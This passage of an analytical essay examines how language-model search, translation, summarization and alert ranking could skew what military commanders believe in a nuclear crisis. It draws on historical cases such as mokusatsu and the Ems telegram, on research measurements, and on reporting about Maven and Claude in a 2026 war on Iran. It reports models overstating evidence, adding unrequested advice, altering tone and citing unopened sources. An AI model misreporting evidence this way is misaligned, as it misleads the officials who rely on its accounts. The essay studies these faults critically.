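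Newer dates can move passages up when a language model reranks search results. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, asked seven models to reorder the top 100 passages for 129 search queries. They then put an invented publication date in front of each passage, without changing its text, and asked the models to rank them again. The passage that had ranked last got the newest date, and the dates became one year older with each step up the ranking. Every model moved passages with newer dates upward. The average date of the top ten became 0.8 to 4.8 years newer, depending on the model and the set of queries, and one passage moved 95 places. When human judges had rated two passages equally relevant, giving the newer date to the one a model had rejected reversed the model's choice up to 25% of the time on average.

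Because the dates were one year apart, a top ten that is 4.8 years newer contains passages from an average of 4.8 places lower down. This change is moderate, and it was smaller in the larger models. The tests used models from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently. In a crisis, the latest report often deserves priority, but a preference for recent dates pushes down older reports that explain the new ones. If the brigade leaves its garrison every October, for example, the evidence is in reports from the previous two years.

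Researchers have also found that retrievers often rank text written by a language model above human text with the same meaning. Two 2026 papers trace this largely to training. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) compares retrievers before and after supervised training, in which a retriever learns from examples of queries matched with relevant passages. Before supervised training, the results were mixed. One retriever, E5-Base, strongly favored machine-written text on a collection of scientific claims, with a relative difference of 117 in the score for the top result, but favored human text by 51 on a collection of general questions. After supervised training, it favored machine-written text on both, by 23 and 29. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) suggests that some superficial features of a text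 happen to predict relevance in the training examples, so the retriever learns to score text with those features higher, and machine-written text has more of them.

These biases matter most where machine-written and human text are stored together. If the files held the analyst's chatbot-written paragraph on a missile brigade, a later search for that brigade would rank it against the original cables. Three of the measured biases would raise its ranking, because it is shorter than the cables, probably names the brigade near the top, and was written by a language model. If it contained a mistake, the search would tend to return the mistake ahead of the evidence against it. As far as the public record shows, no one has measured this in an intelligence archive, but it follows fairly directly from the separate results on each bias. Developers can reduce the preference for machine-written text,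 and retrieving a summary's sources along with it would also help.

### Choosing among meanings

Translation selects differently, because a translator often has to pick one of several meanings of a phrase, and a reader who does not know the language can't tell that there was a choice. Historians have argued about translations in several crises, including the Gulf of Tonkin in 1964, but the best-known case involves nuclear weapons.

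On 26 July 1945 the United States, Britain and China issued the Potsdam Declaration, which demanded Japan's unconditional surrender and threatened "prompt and utter destruction" otherwise. Two days later a reporter asked Prime Minister Kantaro Suzuki for his view. The key word in his reply was *mokusatsu*, whose characters mean "silence" and "kill". American monitors picked up the statement from a Japanese radio transmission. In their translation, printed in the State Department's *Press Conference Statement by Prime Minister Suzuki* (1945), Suzuki called the declaration a rehash and said there was "no other recourse but to ignore it entirely" and fight on. According to an editorial note, Secretary of War Henry Stimson seems to have seen another English version, with the phrase "unworthy of public notice".

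After the war some writers argued that this was a fatal mistranslation. According to *Mokusatsu*, an article published in 1968 in a technical journal of the US National Security Agency, Suzuki meant only that he was withholding comment because his government had not yet decided. In this account, the translator chose a harsher meaning without noting the alternative, and within ten days American officials decided to drop the atomic bomb.

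Naimushin (2021), in *Hiroshima, Mokusatsu and Alleged Mistranslations*, rejects nearly all of this. He traces the theory to a 1950 article by Kazuo Kawai, a historian at Stanford, and argues that it holds only if one takes the word out of its sentence. The prime minister said that the ultimatum had no important value and that Japan would fight on, which is a rejection however one translates *mokusatsu*. Naimushin points out that Japan's news agency had reported the day before that the government would ignore the declaration. He cites several historians who agree, including Chalmers Johnson, who wrote that the word doesn't imply "no comment" even obliquely.

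Naimushin's research into dictionaries undermines the NSA essay in particular. The 1918 and 1931 editions of the standard Japanese-English dictionary defined *mokusatsu* as "take no notice of" and "treat with silent contempt". The milder sense, "remain in a wise and masterly inactivity", first appeared in the 1954 edition. The essay opens with a dictionary entry that includes this milder sense, so its evidence that the word was ambiguous in 1945 comes from a dictionary revised in 1954.

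Some evidence supports the other side. A translator for the news agency who attended the press conference remembered Suzuki saying "no comment". On the morning of the conference, the foreign minister, Togo (1945), cabled his ambassador in Moscow that Tokyo was still awaiting a Soviet reply and that the Soviet attitude to the declaration would affect its planning. Parts of the government were therefore still deliberating, which helps to explain why Suzuki might have wanted to say less, but it doesn't change the content of the transmitted statement.

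The dates also rule out the simplest story, in which the translation of Suzuki's reply prompted the order to use the bomb. The order, reproduced in OSTI's *Handy to Spaatz*, a page from the US Energy Department's information office, is dated 25 July, a day before the Potsdam Declaration and three days before Suzuki spoke. Truman could still have withdrawn it, and he referred to Japan's rejection in his statement of 6 August, so a reply that clearly asked for time might conceivably have mattered, though a softer word in the same defiant sentence probably would not have.

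The episode is therefore a poor example of one word causing a catastrophe, but it is still useful for thinking about machine translation. At least two English versions reached Washington. They agreed on the substance, but "unworthy of public notice" sounds more contemptuous than "ignore". An official who had read only one version could not tell how much of its tone came from the translator.

### What a model does with a threat

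A language model that translates a defense minister's speech makes many such choices on every page and delivers one smooth English text. Russian officials, for example, often promise an *adekvatny* response. The word usually means fitting or proportionate, but translating it as "adequate" would make the promise sound halfhearted. The verbs in a threat matter as much. "We may have to respond" and "we will have to respond" differ by one word, but a commander deciding whether to disperse bombers would read them very differently.

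General measures of translation quality are a poor guide to whether a model conveys the strength of a threat. Many compare a machine's version with a human's across a whole text, so changing "may" to "will" hardly affects the score if nearly every other word matches. A test for crisis use would have to examine threats and hedges separately. Bilingual experts could rate how firm each one is in a set of official statements, and other readers could rate the English versions without seeing the originals. If the English ratings were consistently higher, the model would be making the speakers sound more threatening than they did in their own language. Human translators should take the same test, since they make these choices too.

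The usual remedy is to show alternative readings. The NSA essay says that when research cannot settle which meaning is right, the translator should tell the reader that the word has more than one. In its example, a report says a Cuban farmer "placed a bomb" near the US base at Guantanamo, but the Spanish could equally mean that he "installed a pump". The essay also blames supervisors who insist on a single answer because they don't want to take two to their superiors. A model could list alternatives for every sentence with very little computation, which a tired human linguist could not do.

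Listing every alternative translation would give the officer too many notes to use, so someone has to set a threshold. The sensible threshold is to show an alternative only when it would affect what the officer does. To apply it well, a translation tool would have to consider what the officer might do, and so would already be doing part of the assessment.

Alternative translations can also mislead. A note to Stimson in July 1945 that *mokusatsu* could mean "withhold comment" would have given him a reading that the rest of Suzuki's sentence contradicted. It would be safer to give alternatives for whole sentences rather than single words, and to attach the original so that a linguist can check the translation.

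If the software translates foreign reports before indexing them, the choice of English words also determines which later queries match them. A broadcast about troop "training" may rank high in a search for exercises, but if the same word is translated as "preparation", the broadcast may appear in a search for attack preparations and help confirm the fear that prompted the search.

### Where the operations are close to neutral

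Some requests leave the software almost nothing to choose. If the officer asks for an embassy cable by its number, there is one right answer, and she can see at once whether she has it. A request for every report from one radar station since midnight leaves almost as little to choose, provided the software returns all of them with a count, not just the best matches. A search for an exact phrase that returns every hit is also close to neutral, although the officer still picks the phrase and the search will miss spelling variants. In translation, dates, coordinates and lists of equipment leave less room for interpretation than a minister's warning, and a second translator can check them quickly.

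In these cases the request specifies what should be returned, and the reader can tell when something is missing. Neither is true of a question such as "What is the adversary preparing?" Searching on that question and fetching a numbered cable both count as retrieval, so the functional line would permit both, even though the search can leave out eight of the ten reports that point to an exercise.

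## How a summary changes what its reader believes

Once the search has returned twenty reports, a language model can condense them into one page for the commander. Any summary, whether a person or a program writes it, omits material, combines separate items into one account and rewords the rest. Each of these steps can change what the commander believes, even if every sentence on the page is true.

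If a report describes forty fuel trucks at a missile base and mentions that the same convoy came last spring, a summary that includes the trucks but not the earlier visit is accurate but more alarming than the report. Combining sources can also add alarm, even when nothing is left out. If one source reports that a brigade has canceled leave and another that a hospital in the same province is clearing beds, a sentence that joins the two suggests a single plan, although neither source claimed a connection.

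Rewording the same facts can change what people choose. *CogBias* (2026), a paper on errors of judgment in language models, cites the standard example from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. If a disease threatens 600 people, "200 will be saved" and "400 will die" describe the same program, but people choose differently depending on which description they read. Reviews of such experiments have found moderate effects. A summary for the commander could likewise predict that dispersal would save seven bombers in ten or that it would lose three in ten.

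### The Ems telegram

The best-known political case is a telegram from July 1870. Prince Leopold, from a branch of the Prussian royal family, had accepted an offer of the Spanish throne, then withdrew after France objected. On 13 July the French ambassador, Count Benedetti, stopped King Wilhelm I of Prussia on a promenade in Ems and asked him to promise never again to consent to such a candidacy. The king refused.

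Heinrich Abeken, an official traveling with the king, telegraphed an account to the chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, in Berlin. Abeken passed on the king's suggestion that Bismarck tell the press and Prussia's ambassadors about the demand and its rejection. Bismarck published a shorter version of the account that evening.

| Point | Abeken's report | Bismarck's version |
|---|---|---|
| Leopold's withdrawal | Mentioned in passing, as news the king was waiting for | Placed first, as something France already knew |
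| The meeting | Benedetti stopped the king and pressed him "in a very importunate manner" | The ambassador "made a further demand"; no conversation described |
| The king's answer | He refused "somewhat sternly", gave his reasons and said his government was not involved | Left out |
| Later that day | The king received a message confirming the withdrawal | Left out |
| Refusal to meet again | Because of the ambassador's persistence, and on the advice of two officials | "Thereupon", directly after the demand |
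| Message to the ambassador, through an aide | The king now had confirmation of the news and had nothing further to say | The king had nothing further to communicate |

The most important cut is in the last row. In Abeken's account, the aide told Benedetti that the king now had confirmation of the news that the ambassador had already received from Paris, so "nothing further to say" meant roughly that the matter was closed. Without the mention of that confirmation, the phrase reads as a dismissal. The word "thereupon" also merges separate events, making the king's refusal to see the ambassador look like an immediate answer to the demand, although hours and another message had come between them.

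Bismarck invented almost nothing when he edited the Ems telegram. He also removed words unfriendly to France, including "importunate" and "sternly". A checker looking for false statements would have passed his version, and one counting hostile words might have judged it milder than the original.

Translation made things worse. The king had sent his *Adjutant*, a high-ranking aide, but the French news agency Havas rendered the word as *adjudant*, a non-commissioned officer. Most French papers printed this on 14 July, the anniversary of the storming of the Bastille, and readers concluded that the king had snubbed their ambassador by sending an underling. German readers of the same text thought the ambassador had insulted their king. Crowds in Paris called for war, and France declared it on 19 July.

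Historians now think the telegram did less to cause the war than people commonly believe. In their account, Napoleon III had already decided on war to strengthen his regime, and France fought because it expected to win. Bismarck wanted to provoke the French, and told friends that his text would act like a red rag on a bull, but he had not planned the whole crisis, though he later let people believe he had. The French government could also have waited for its own ambassador's account. The telegram is therefore good evidence that cutting a text can change what the public believes, but weak evidence that a summary can start a war among leaders who don't already want one.

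### Claims that grow broader

A language model may distort in a consistent direction even though it has no reason to provoke anyone. Caballero and Jenkins report that by 2024 a US Pacific Air Forces team had already built a prototype that condensed incoming mission reports for commanders, and thousands of intelligence analysts were using a CIA tool called Osiris to get annotated summaries of public material. They warn that invented content in a wartime summary could be catastrophic if it reached senior decision-makers.

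Much of the distortion researchers have measured in summaries is subtler than made-up facts. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with their sources, 200 scientific abstracts and 100 full medical articles. (This is Uwe Peters, a philosopher, not the Heritage Foundation's Peters.) The study looked for three ways a summary can broaden a conclusion. The summary can turn a finding about particular patients into a statement about patients in general. It can restate a past-tense result in the present tense, so that a treatment that "was" effective in a trial "is" effective. It can also turn a description into advice.

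Six of the ten models produced broader conclusions significantly more often than the original abstracts did. The table gives some results for 100 medical abstracts. The second column of figures is for summaries written by models that were told not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Text | Share with a broad conclusion, plain request | Share when told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | |
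| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

The three Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the original texts. For most of the other models, asking for accuracy made the problem worse. Peters and Chin-Yee guess that mentioning inaccuracy in a prompt makes it more likely.

Their measure shows whether a conclusion became broader, but not whether the broader version was justified. Some of the changes are trivial in a medical journal but would matter in a crisis. For example, "the brigade fuelled two missiles on Monday" and "the brigade is fuelling missiles" differ mainly in tense, but the second means the fuelling is still going on.

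Given a plain request for a summary, the four older models turned a description into advice in 1.5% to 3% of their summaries of the 200 abstracts. For example, one abstract stated that the findings had implications for government communicators, and Claude 2 wrote that communicators should consider using more formal designs. The models deleted advice that was in the original slightly more often, in 2% to 5% of cases. A model allowed only to summarize would therefore occasionally recommend something without being asked, and would sometimes omit a human analyst's recommendation that the commander ought to see.

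### Changes of tone and what readers choose

*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a summary's tone differs from its source's, and whether the difference changes a reader's decision. On average across the models tested, the summary changed the tone in 26.42% of cases and gave extra weight to the early part of the source in 10.12%.

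*How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, an account from the researchers' university, UC San Diego, describes the experiment, in which 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or model-written summaries of those reviews. Those who read the originals said they would buy the product in 52% of cases, and those who read the summaries in 84%. This 32-percentage-point gap is a decision shift, the difference in the share of people choosing an action when they read a model's output instead of the full record.

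The 32-point effect comes from summaries that the researchers chose because their tone had changed drastically, for example from negative to positive. Such reversals are rare. An earlier version of the study, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), examined 1,000 electronics reviews and found that the tone went from positive to negative, or the reverse, in about 1.6% to 4% of the summaries, depending on the model. If only those summaries moved readers, the average effect over all summaries would be about one point or less. For a leader who reads one page at the decisive moment, the average matters less than whether that page reverses the tone of its source.

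The 26% figure may also include changes that a careful person would make. In one example, a reviewer likes a tablet's apps and speed, complains about its storage and battery, and finally returns it. GPT-3.5's summary kept both the praise and the complaints and reported the return. The summary was arguably fair, but it counted as a change of framing because the model that did the scoring labeled the original neutral and the summary negative. The models tested were also small or old, and the newest were modest open models from 2025.

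The direction of the change varies with the material. In the earlier version's 1,000 broadcast news interviews, summaries of negative interviews became neutral somewhat more often than summaries of neutral ones became negative. *Soft Deception by Design*, a researcher's slides hosted by the US Federal Trade Commission, reports that AI summaries of hotel reviews were on average more favorable than the reviews, especially for poor hotels and hotels with few reviews. This evidence gives no good reason to expect that models always exaggerate threats. If they softened embassy cables in a similar way, the likelier danger would be that a real warning sounded routine.

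### Joining evidence in current systems

The experiments described so far mostly condensed one text at a time, but the officer has twenty reports that partly disagree. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) studied that harder task in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, using current systems that search for documents and write reports with citations. They call it "smoothing" when a conclusion has some support but is stronger or broader than the cited documents justify.

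Their program extracts the main conclusions from a report. For each one, a language model searches the cited documents for support, and another searches them for qualifications and contrary evidence. The program then groups this evidence by topic, and a model scores the conclusion for smoothing, from 1 (none) to 5. A score of 3 or more means the conclusion is materially misleading.

Every system produced conclusions at that level. On the largest of four sets of questions, they made up 27% of the conclusions from GPT-5.6 Sol, 29% from GPT-5.6 Luna, 52% from Claude Opus 5.5, 60% from Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% from Gemini Deep Research. Severe cases were rarer, at 2% to 6% for the first four systems and 35% for Gemini.

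These rates are probably somewhat too high. Two people scored 73 of the conclusions by the same rules and gave the same score 58% of the time. One of them agreed with only 62% of the judge's ratings of 3 or more. But even if more than a third of the flags are wrong, a substantial share of conclusions from the better systems are still stronger than their evidence.

One recurring pattern is "unsupported composition", in which the evidence supports each part of a statement but not the combination. The sentence about canceled leave and hospital beds would be an example if it ended "in preparation for an attack". Smoothing was also stronger when the question asked which of two approaches looked more promising. The writers think such a question pushes the system to choose, and that the system then drops qualifications to justify its choice. The question "Is this an attack or an exercise?" also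 asks for a choice between two options.

Repetition can also distort a summary that merges several sources. Zhai and Ching (2026) argue that AI summaries of Amazon reviews overrepresent fake ones because the summaries draw out themes shared by many reviews, and fake reviews resemble one another more than genuine ones do. Intelligence files have near-duplicates too, since several agencies may report the same intercept. A summary that treats these reports as a common theme could present one source as a consensus, and an adversary who planted the same story in several places would benefit.

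### From "possible" to "likely"

An intelligence report may state three things about uncertainty: how likely something is, how confident the analyst is in that judgment, and where the information came from. Suppose a report labels the arrival of warheads at a missile base "possible, low confidence, single source". A daily summary shortens this to "warheads may have arrived". A briefing then combines that with the presence of the fuel trucks and concludes that the base is "likely" preparing its missiles. Each writer made only a small change, but the commander cannot tell that the claim about warheads came from one person whose reliability nobody had established.

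Words like these need fixed meanings because readers attach very different numbers to them. In 1951, US analysts called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a founder of CIA analysis, asked the people who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets the standards for US analytic writing, ties words of likelihood to probability ranges. "Likely" means 55% to 80%, "unlikely" 20% to 45%, and "almost certain" 95% to 99%. Under the directive, analysts should also not state a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. "Possible" is not on the scale, so a model that replaces it with "likely" adds a probability that no analyst gave.

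A summary that merges uncertain reports carelessly can overstate the conclusion they support. Suppose an attack is the right conclusion only if three reports are all true, and each is "likely", with a 60% chance of being true. If the reports are independent, the chance that all three are true is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, which is "unlikely" on these ranges. Reports about one brigade are seldom independent, so the real figure would usually be higher, but it could never exceed 60%. A summary that lists the three reports and concludes "very likely" has raised the probability when it should have lowered it.

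Models can broaden a conclusion without deleting its cautious words. Peters and Chin-Yee found that many of the broadened conclusions still contained "may" or "suggests", so a test that only counted surviving hedges would miss them. Singha Roy and colleagues found some cruder overstatements in reports, such as "the best approach" for a method and "definitively proves" for a result.

Models may overstate findings partly because of how they are trained. Developers often adjust models according to which answers human raters prefer, and Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that raters prefer confident, widely applicable answers to hedged ones. Another possible cause is the models' own preference for sweeping general statements about research. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that language models rated such statements more highly than laypeople or experts did, and that ChatGPT-5 preferred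 them for scientific reporting, where people clearly disfavored them. If models judge intelligence reporting the same way, a model that checks another model's summary might approve its overstatements.

Short summaries also tend to overstate certainty, because their headings have room for a claim but seldom for the doubts about it. Misleading headlines were already a problem in the human-written intelligence briefings that preceded the Iraq war.

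### Do people summarize any better?

Supporters of model-written summaries can fairly reply that people distort too. Bismarck did so when he edited the Ems telegram, as did whoever left *adjudant* in the French text. Earlier studies also found that scientists and science reporters often overstate results. If an officer's summary would be as distorted as the model's, forbidding the model's would not help.

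Peters and Chin-Yee took 100 medical articles that specialists had summarized for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors, and had GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarize the same articles. The specialists' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they drew broad conclusions. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the specialists'. If 30% of the specialists' summaries had a broad conclusion, for example, that odds ratio would imply about 68% of the models' summaries did, not five times as many.

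On this evidence the models were clearly worse than careful experts who had time to read. But nobody in the study worked under the officer's conditions, with several hundred reports and twenty minutes to read them. Other comparisons are more favorable to models. Caballero and Jenkins cite one in which several models matched people at summarizing news, and Peters and Chin-Yee mention another in which readers preferred the best models' clinical summaries to human ones for completeness and correctness. These findings are compatible, since a summary can cover more of its source and still overstate the conclusion.

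Neither Alessa and colleagues' shopping experiment nor Singha Roy and colleagues' scores include human-written summaries, so we can't tell from them whether people would have done better. The 2025 comparison also used models that are now old, and rankings change. Claude models stayed closest to their sources in that study, but in the 2026 tests, which measured a different fault, OpenAI's two models did better than Anthropic's. An agency that chose a summarizer from the earlier results would have had little reason to trust the model that replaced it a year later.

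Staff officers make different mistakes from one another, and a colleague may notice one, but a model that many offices share could introduce the same slant in all of them. Peters and Chin-Yee gave several models the same texts again and found that the models' tendency to overgeneralize was stable.

### Safeguards that researchers have tested

Links to sources are the most familiar safeguard. Every system that Singha Roy and colleagues tested was designed to supply them, but smoothing was still common, perhaps partly because the systems often cited pages they had not opened. On the largest set of questions, Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited and Sonnet 5 opened only 2%. For the rest, they relied on search excerpts. Links help readers who follow them, but an officer who is short of time will follow few.

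The same study tested whether reading the full documents, instructions to match each claim to its evidence, or both would help. The figures are the share of conclusions that scored 3 or more.

| Condition | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web search | 29% | 61% |
| Search plus instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents plus instructions | 12% | 25% |

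The combination removed more than half of the misleading conclusions in both models, the clearest improvement in any of these studies. The reports also became 30% to 40% longer, which is a drawback when the page is meant to be short. The result seems to conflict with the 2025 finding that asking for accuracy backfired, but the instructions differed. The earlier one only told the model not to introduce inaccuracies. The later ones asked it to fit its claims to the evidence, and they worked much better when the model was given that evidence. The models were also more than a year newer.

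Other adjustments have had mixed results. Lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how much its wording varies, from 0.7 to zero reduced the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%, but many chat programs don't let users change it. Alessa and colleagues tried 18 methods for correcting problems with tone, coverage and invented facts, and found none that worked everywhere. Requiring a model to give equal space to the beginning, middle and end of a text made its summaries cover more of the text, but the share of summaries that leaned toward the beginning rose from 7.0% to 15.1%.

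A required dissent line would show the reader the best contrary evidence. In a related test, Singha Roy and colleagues gave Luna and Sonnet 5 the supporting and contrary passages that their program had collected and asked for a revised report. Scores on an expert-written marking scheme rose by 4.4 and 12.0 points, compared with 0.4 and 1.1 for a revision without new material. The passages were at most a fifth as long as the full documents and improved the reports at least as much. The scheme measured the reports' general quality, so the gains don't show that a dissent line would help a commander judge a crisis better.

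Comparing two summaries of the same reports could expose a slant if the summaries are independent. Two runs of one model probably wouldn't be, because the tendency was stable on retesting. Two different models might disagree visibly, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and LLaMA 3.3 would have on many of the medical abstracts. A person who had read some of the originals would be a more independent check than either model. If the summaries disagreed, the officer would have to choose which one to give the commander, or hand over both and use up more of the time the model was supposed to save.

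## How ranking and alerts direct attention

A summary can be accurate and fairly worded and still mislead a commander who stops reading halfway down. The order of the items determines what he reads before time runs out, and an alert pulls him away from what he was reading. Ordering and alerting are both forms of prioritization, which the functional line neither permits nor forbids.

### A score, a threshold and an order

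Software that prioritizes usually gives each item a score, raises an alert for any item that passes a threshold, and lists the rest from highest to lowest. Missile warning already involves a version of this. Agahi reports that in 2024 the defense company Northrop Grumman was developing software that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate the likelihood that the object is a missile. The aim is to reduce false tracks, so someone has to decide how low that likelihood must be before the software dismisses an object.

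That decision trades one mistake for another. Let p be the probability that a report is a genuine sign of attack, and suppose a missed attack is w times as bad as a false alarm. Ignoring the report risks a harm of w × p, and raising it risks a harm of 1 − p. Raising it is better when w × p is larger than 1 − p, which works out to

p > 1 / (1 + w)

The threshold for raising a report depends on w, which is how many times worse a missed attack would be than a false alarm. If the two mistakes are equally bad, w is 1 and the software should raise only reports that are more than 50% likely to be genuine. If a missed attack is 9 times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%, and at 99 times it falls to 1%. Intelligence cannot determine w, because w measures how bad the outcomes would be relative to each other. In most fields people can lean toward caution, but in a nuclear crisis neither mistake is clearly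 the cautious one, because a missed attack could destroy the bombers on the ground and a false alarm could start the war.

When reports differ only in p, a change in w moves the threshold but not the order. Real reports also differ in what is at stake, so a fuller score might be

score = w × p × M − (1 − p) × F

where M is the harm if the report is genuine and nobody reads it in time, and F is the harm if it is innocent but causes alarm, each on a scale from 0 to 10. The five reports below are invented.

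| Report | p | M | F | Score if w = 1 | Score if w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept from a single source: an order to fuel missiles | 0.2 | 10 | 5 | −2.0 (last) | 16.0 (first) |
| A missile brigade has left its garrison | 0.3 | 5 | 2 | 0.1 (third) | 13.6 (second) |
| Fuel trucks have arrived at a missile base | 0.3 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 (first) | 11.3 (third) |
| A hospital near the base is clearing beds | 0.2 | 3 | 1 | −0.2 (fourth) | 5.2 (fourth) |
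| The defense ministry announces an exercise | 0.1 | 3 | 0 | 0.3 (second) | 3.0 (last) |

The ministry's announcement gets a p of 0.1, because an exercise can be cover for an attack, and an F of zero, because it would frighten nobody.

If the officer has time for only two reports, a weight of 1 puts the fuel trucks and the announced exercise in front of her, and she will probably conclude that she is looking at an exercise. With a weight of 10 she reads about the fuelling order and the departed brigade, and will probably conclude that she is not. The reports and their probabilities are the same in both cases, and neither list contains any advice. If the software sends an alert for every score above zero, a weight of 1 produces three alerts and leaves out the intercept. A weight of 10 produces five, so the alerts no longer help her tell the reports apart.

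Here the weight is at least visible, and a general or a minister could argue about it. A language model that puts "the most important reports first" has no such number to inspect. Its order comes from its training, and a new version or a reworded request could change it. Testers could estimate the model's implied weight by giving it many invented reports with different stakes and probabilities and studying how it ranks them. A human watch officer doesn't publish a weight either, but she can explain her choices, and a commander who has worked with her for a year knows whether she tends to raise false alarms.

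### Alerts about rare events

Alerts can also be mostly false when the event they warn of is very rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 reports are genuine signs of attack, and the software flags 9 of those 10 and 5% of the harmless reports. It will send about 509 alerts, of which only 9 are genuine, so more than 98% are false. A vendor could still truthfully advertise the software as 95% accurate, because it classified about 95% of the reports correctly.

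The New Republic reports that Ambient, military prediction software from Rhombus Power, made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 were accurate. The magazine suggests that this 78% rate may not be good enough for nuclear conflict. The total doesn't separate missed events from false alarms, or easy predictions from hard ones, so it gives an officer little help in deciding whether to trust a particular alert.

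Good sorting can also ease tensions. Rhombus officials told Politico that their system had helped to defuse a flare-up between India and Pakistan by identifying activity at Pakistani bases that others could have mistaken for nuclear escalation. This is the company's own account, but the mechanism is plausible, since a tool that ranks the innocent explanation higher could keep a tired analyst from raising a false alarm.

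### What order does to readers

The best-known experiments on the order of search results concern elections. *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact on the outcomes of elections* (Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson, 2015) reports five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. The American participants read about the two candidates for prime minister in Australia's 2010 election, said which they preferred, used a mock search engine for up to 15 minutes, and then stated their preference again. All of them could open the same 30 web pages. The top results favored one candidate for the first group and his opponent for the second, and the third group saw a mixed order.

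In the largest American experiment, the number of people who supported the candidate at the top of the results rose by 37.1%. If 50 people in 100 had supported that candidate beforehand, about 69 would have done so afterwards. Epstein and Robertson also found that they could hide the slant from participants by placing a page favoring the other candidate among the top results.

The Americans knew little about Australian politicians, which probably made them easy to sway. When the researchers tested real voters in India during the 2014 national election, the increase was 10.6%. An officer, like the Indian voters, knows her subject, but she has much less time and more to lose.

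Epstein, Robertson and two colleagues repeated the experiment with 3,600 people in 39 countries and got an increase of 39.0% (*Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, 2017). A warning that the ranking was biased reduced the increase to 22.1%, and a more detailed warning reduced it to 13.8%. The effect disappeared only when the results alternated between pages for each side.

Other researchers have questioned whether order is the cause. In *This Is Not What We Ordered*, Draws and colleagues (2021) gave people with mild opinions on five debated topics search results that were balanced overall but ranked with varying bias. Opinions changed by about the same amount however biased the ranking was. Exploratory analysis suggested that people adopted the majority view among the results they examined. The two findings may be compatible, because a ranking can influence people mainly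 by determining what they open. If so, order matters far more for an officer who reads only two of the five reports in the table than for one who reads all five.

Search tools can also place a model-written answer above the ranked results. The Pew Research Center (2025), in *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*, studied the browsing of 900 American adults. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when an AI summary appeared, compared with 15% when no summary appeared. They clicked a link inside the summary in 1% of visits. The study was observational, and questions that trigger a summary may need less reading anyway. Still, if officers behave similarly, they will read the model's answer first and often read nothing else.

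### Maven and Claude in the war against Iran

No public record shows how ranked lists affect nuclear commanders, but there is now one from a conventional war. The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. American planners used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite imagery, intelligence and data on forces, and which includes Anthropic's language model Claude. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours and 13,000 after a month.

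Descriptions of Claude's own work mostly concern sorting and summary. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, writes that Claude "quickly scans and summarizes relevant documents" for Maven. *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), a Defense One commentary on US Central Command, which ran the American campaign, describes Claude as an add-on that helps the operator use Maven's other parts and does not directly recommend targets. Its source for this is Shashank Joshi of The Economist.

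Other accounts describe a larger role for Claude. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios", none of which is retrieval, translation or summarization.

If the reporting is right, Maven as a whole did prioritize targets. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post report, says that the system suggested targets during the planning, gave their precise coordinates and ranked them by importance. News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026) puts the number of suggested targets in the hundreds and attributes them to Maven and Claude together. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* credits Claude with suggesting roughly 1,000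 on the first day, but that may be the number of strikes. According to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026), senior officials told reporters that the Pentagon had relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons for them.

Some of Maven's output goes further than ranking and alerts. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a Pentagon official had Maven turn an observed threat into a targeting workflow and present a commander with options. In the same article, Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI center at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says the system surveys the theater to determine the best course of action against a target, which amounts to a recommendation.

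Officials described the tools more modestly. Adm. Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said they sift data in seconds so that leaders can "cut through the noise", and that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot. Although this sounds like search and summary, a program can cut through noise only if someone has set a threshold for what counts as noise, and Cooper did not say how his command sets it.

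The campaign also shows how a choice of objective can be built into a ranked list. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that commanders were using these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. He said the systems did not address whether more strikes would bring victory. A planner could accept every item on such a list as a legitimate, well-documented target and still be following a strategy that nobody had examined. The equivalent in a nuclear crisis would be a list that ranks missile bases by their share of the adversary's force and leaves out how the adversary would react to an attack on them.

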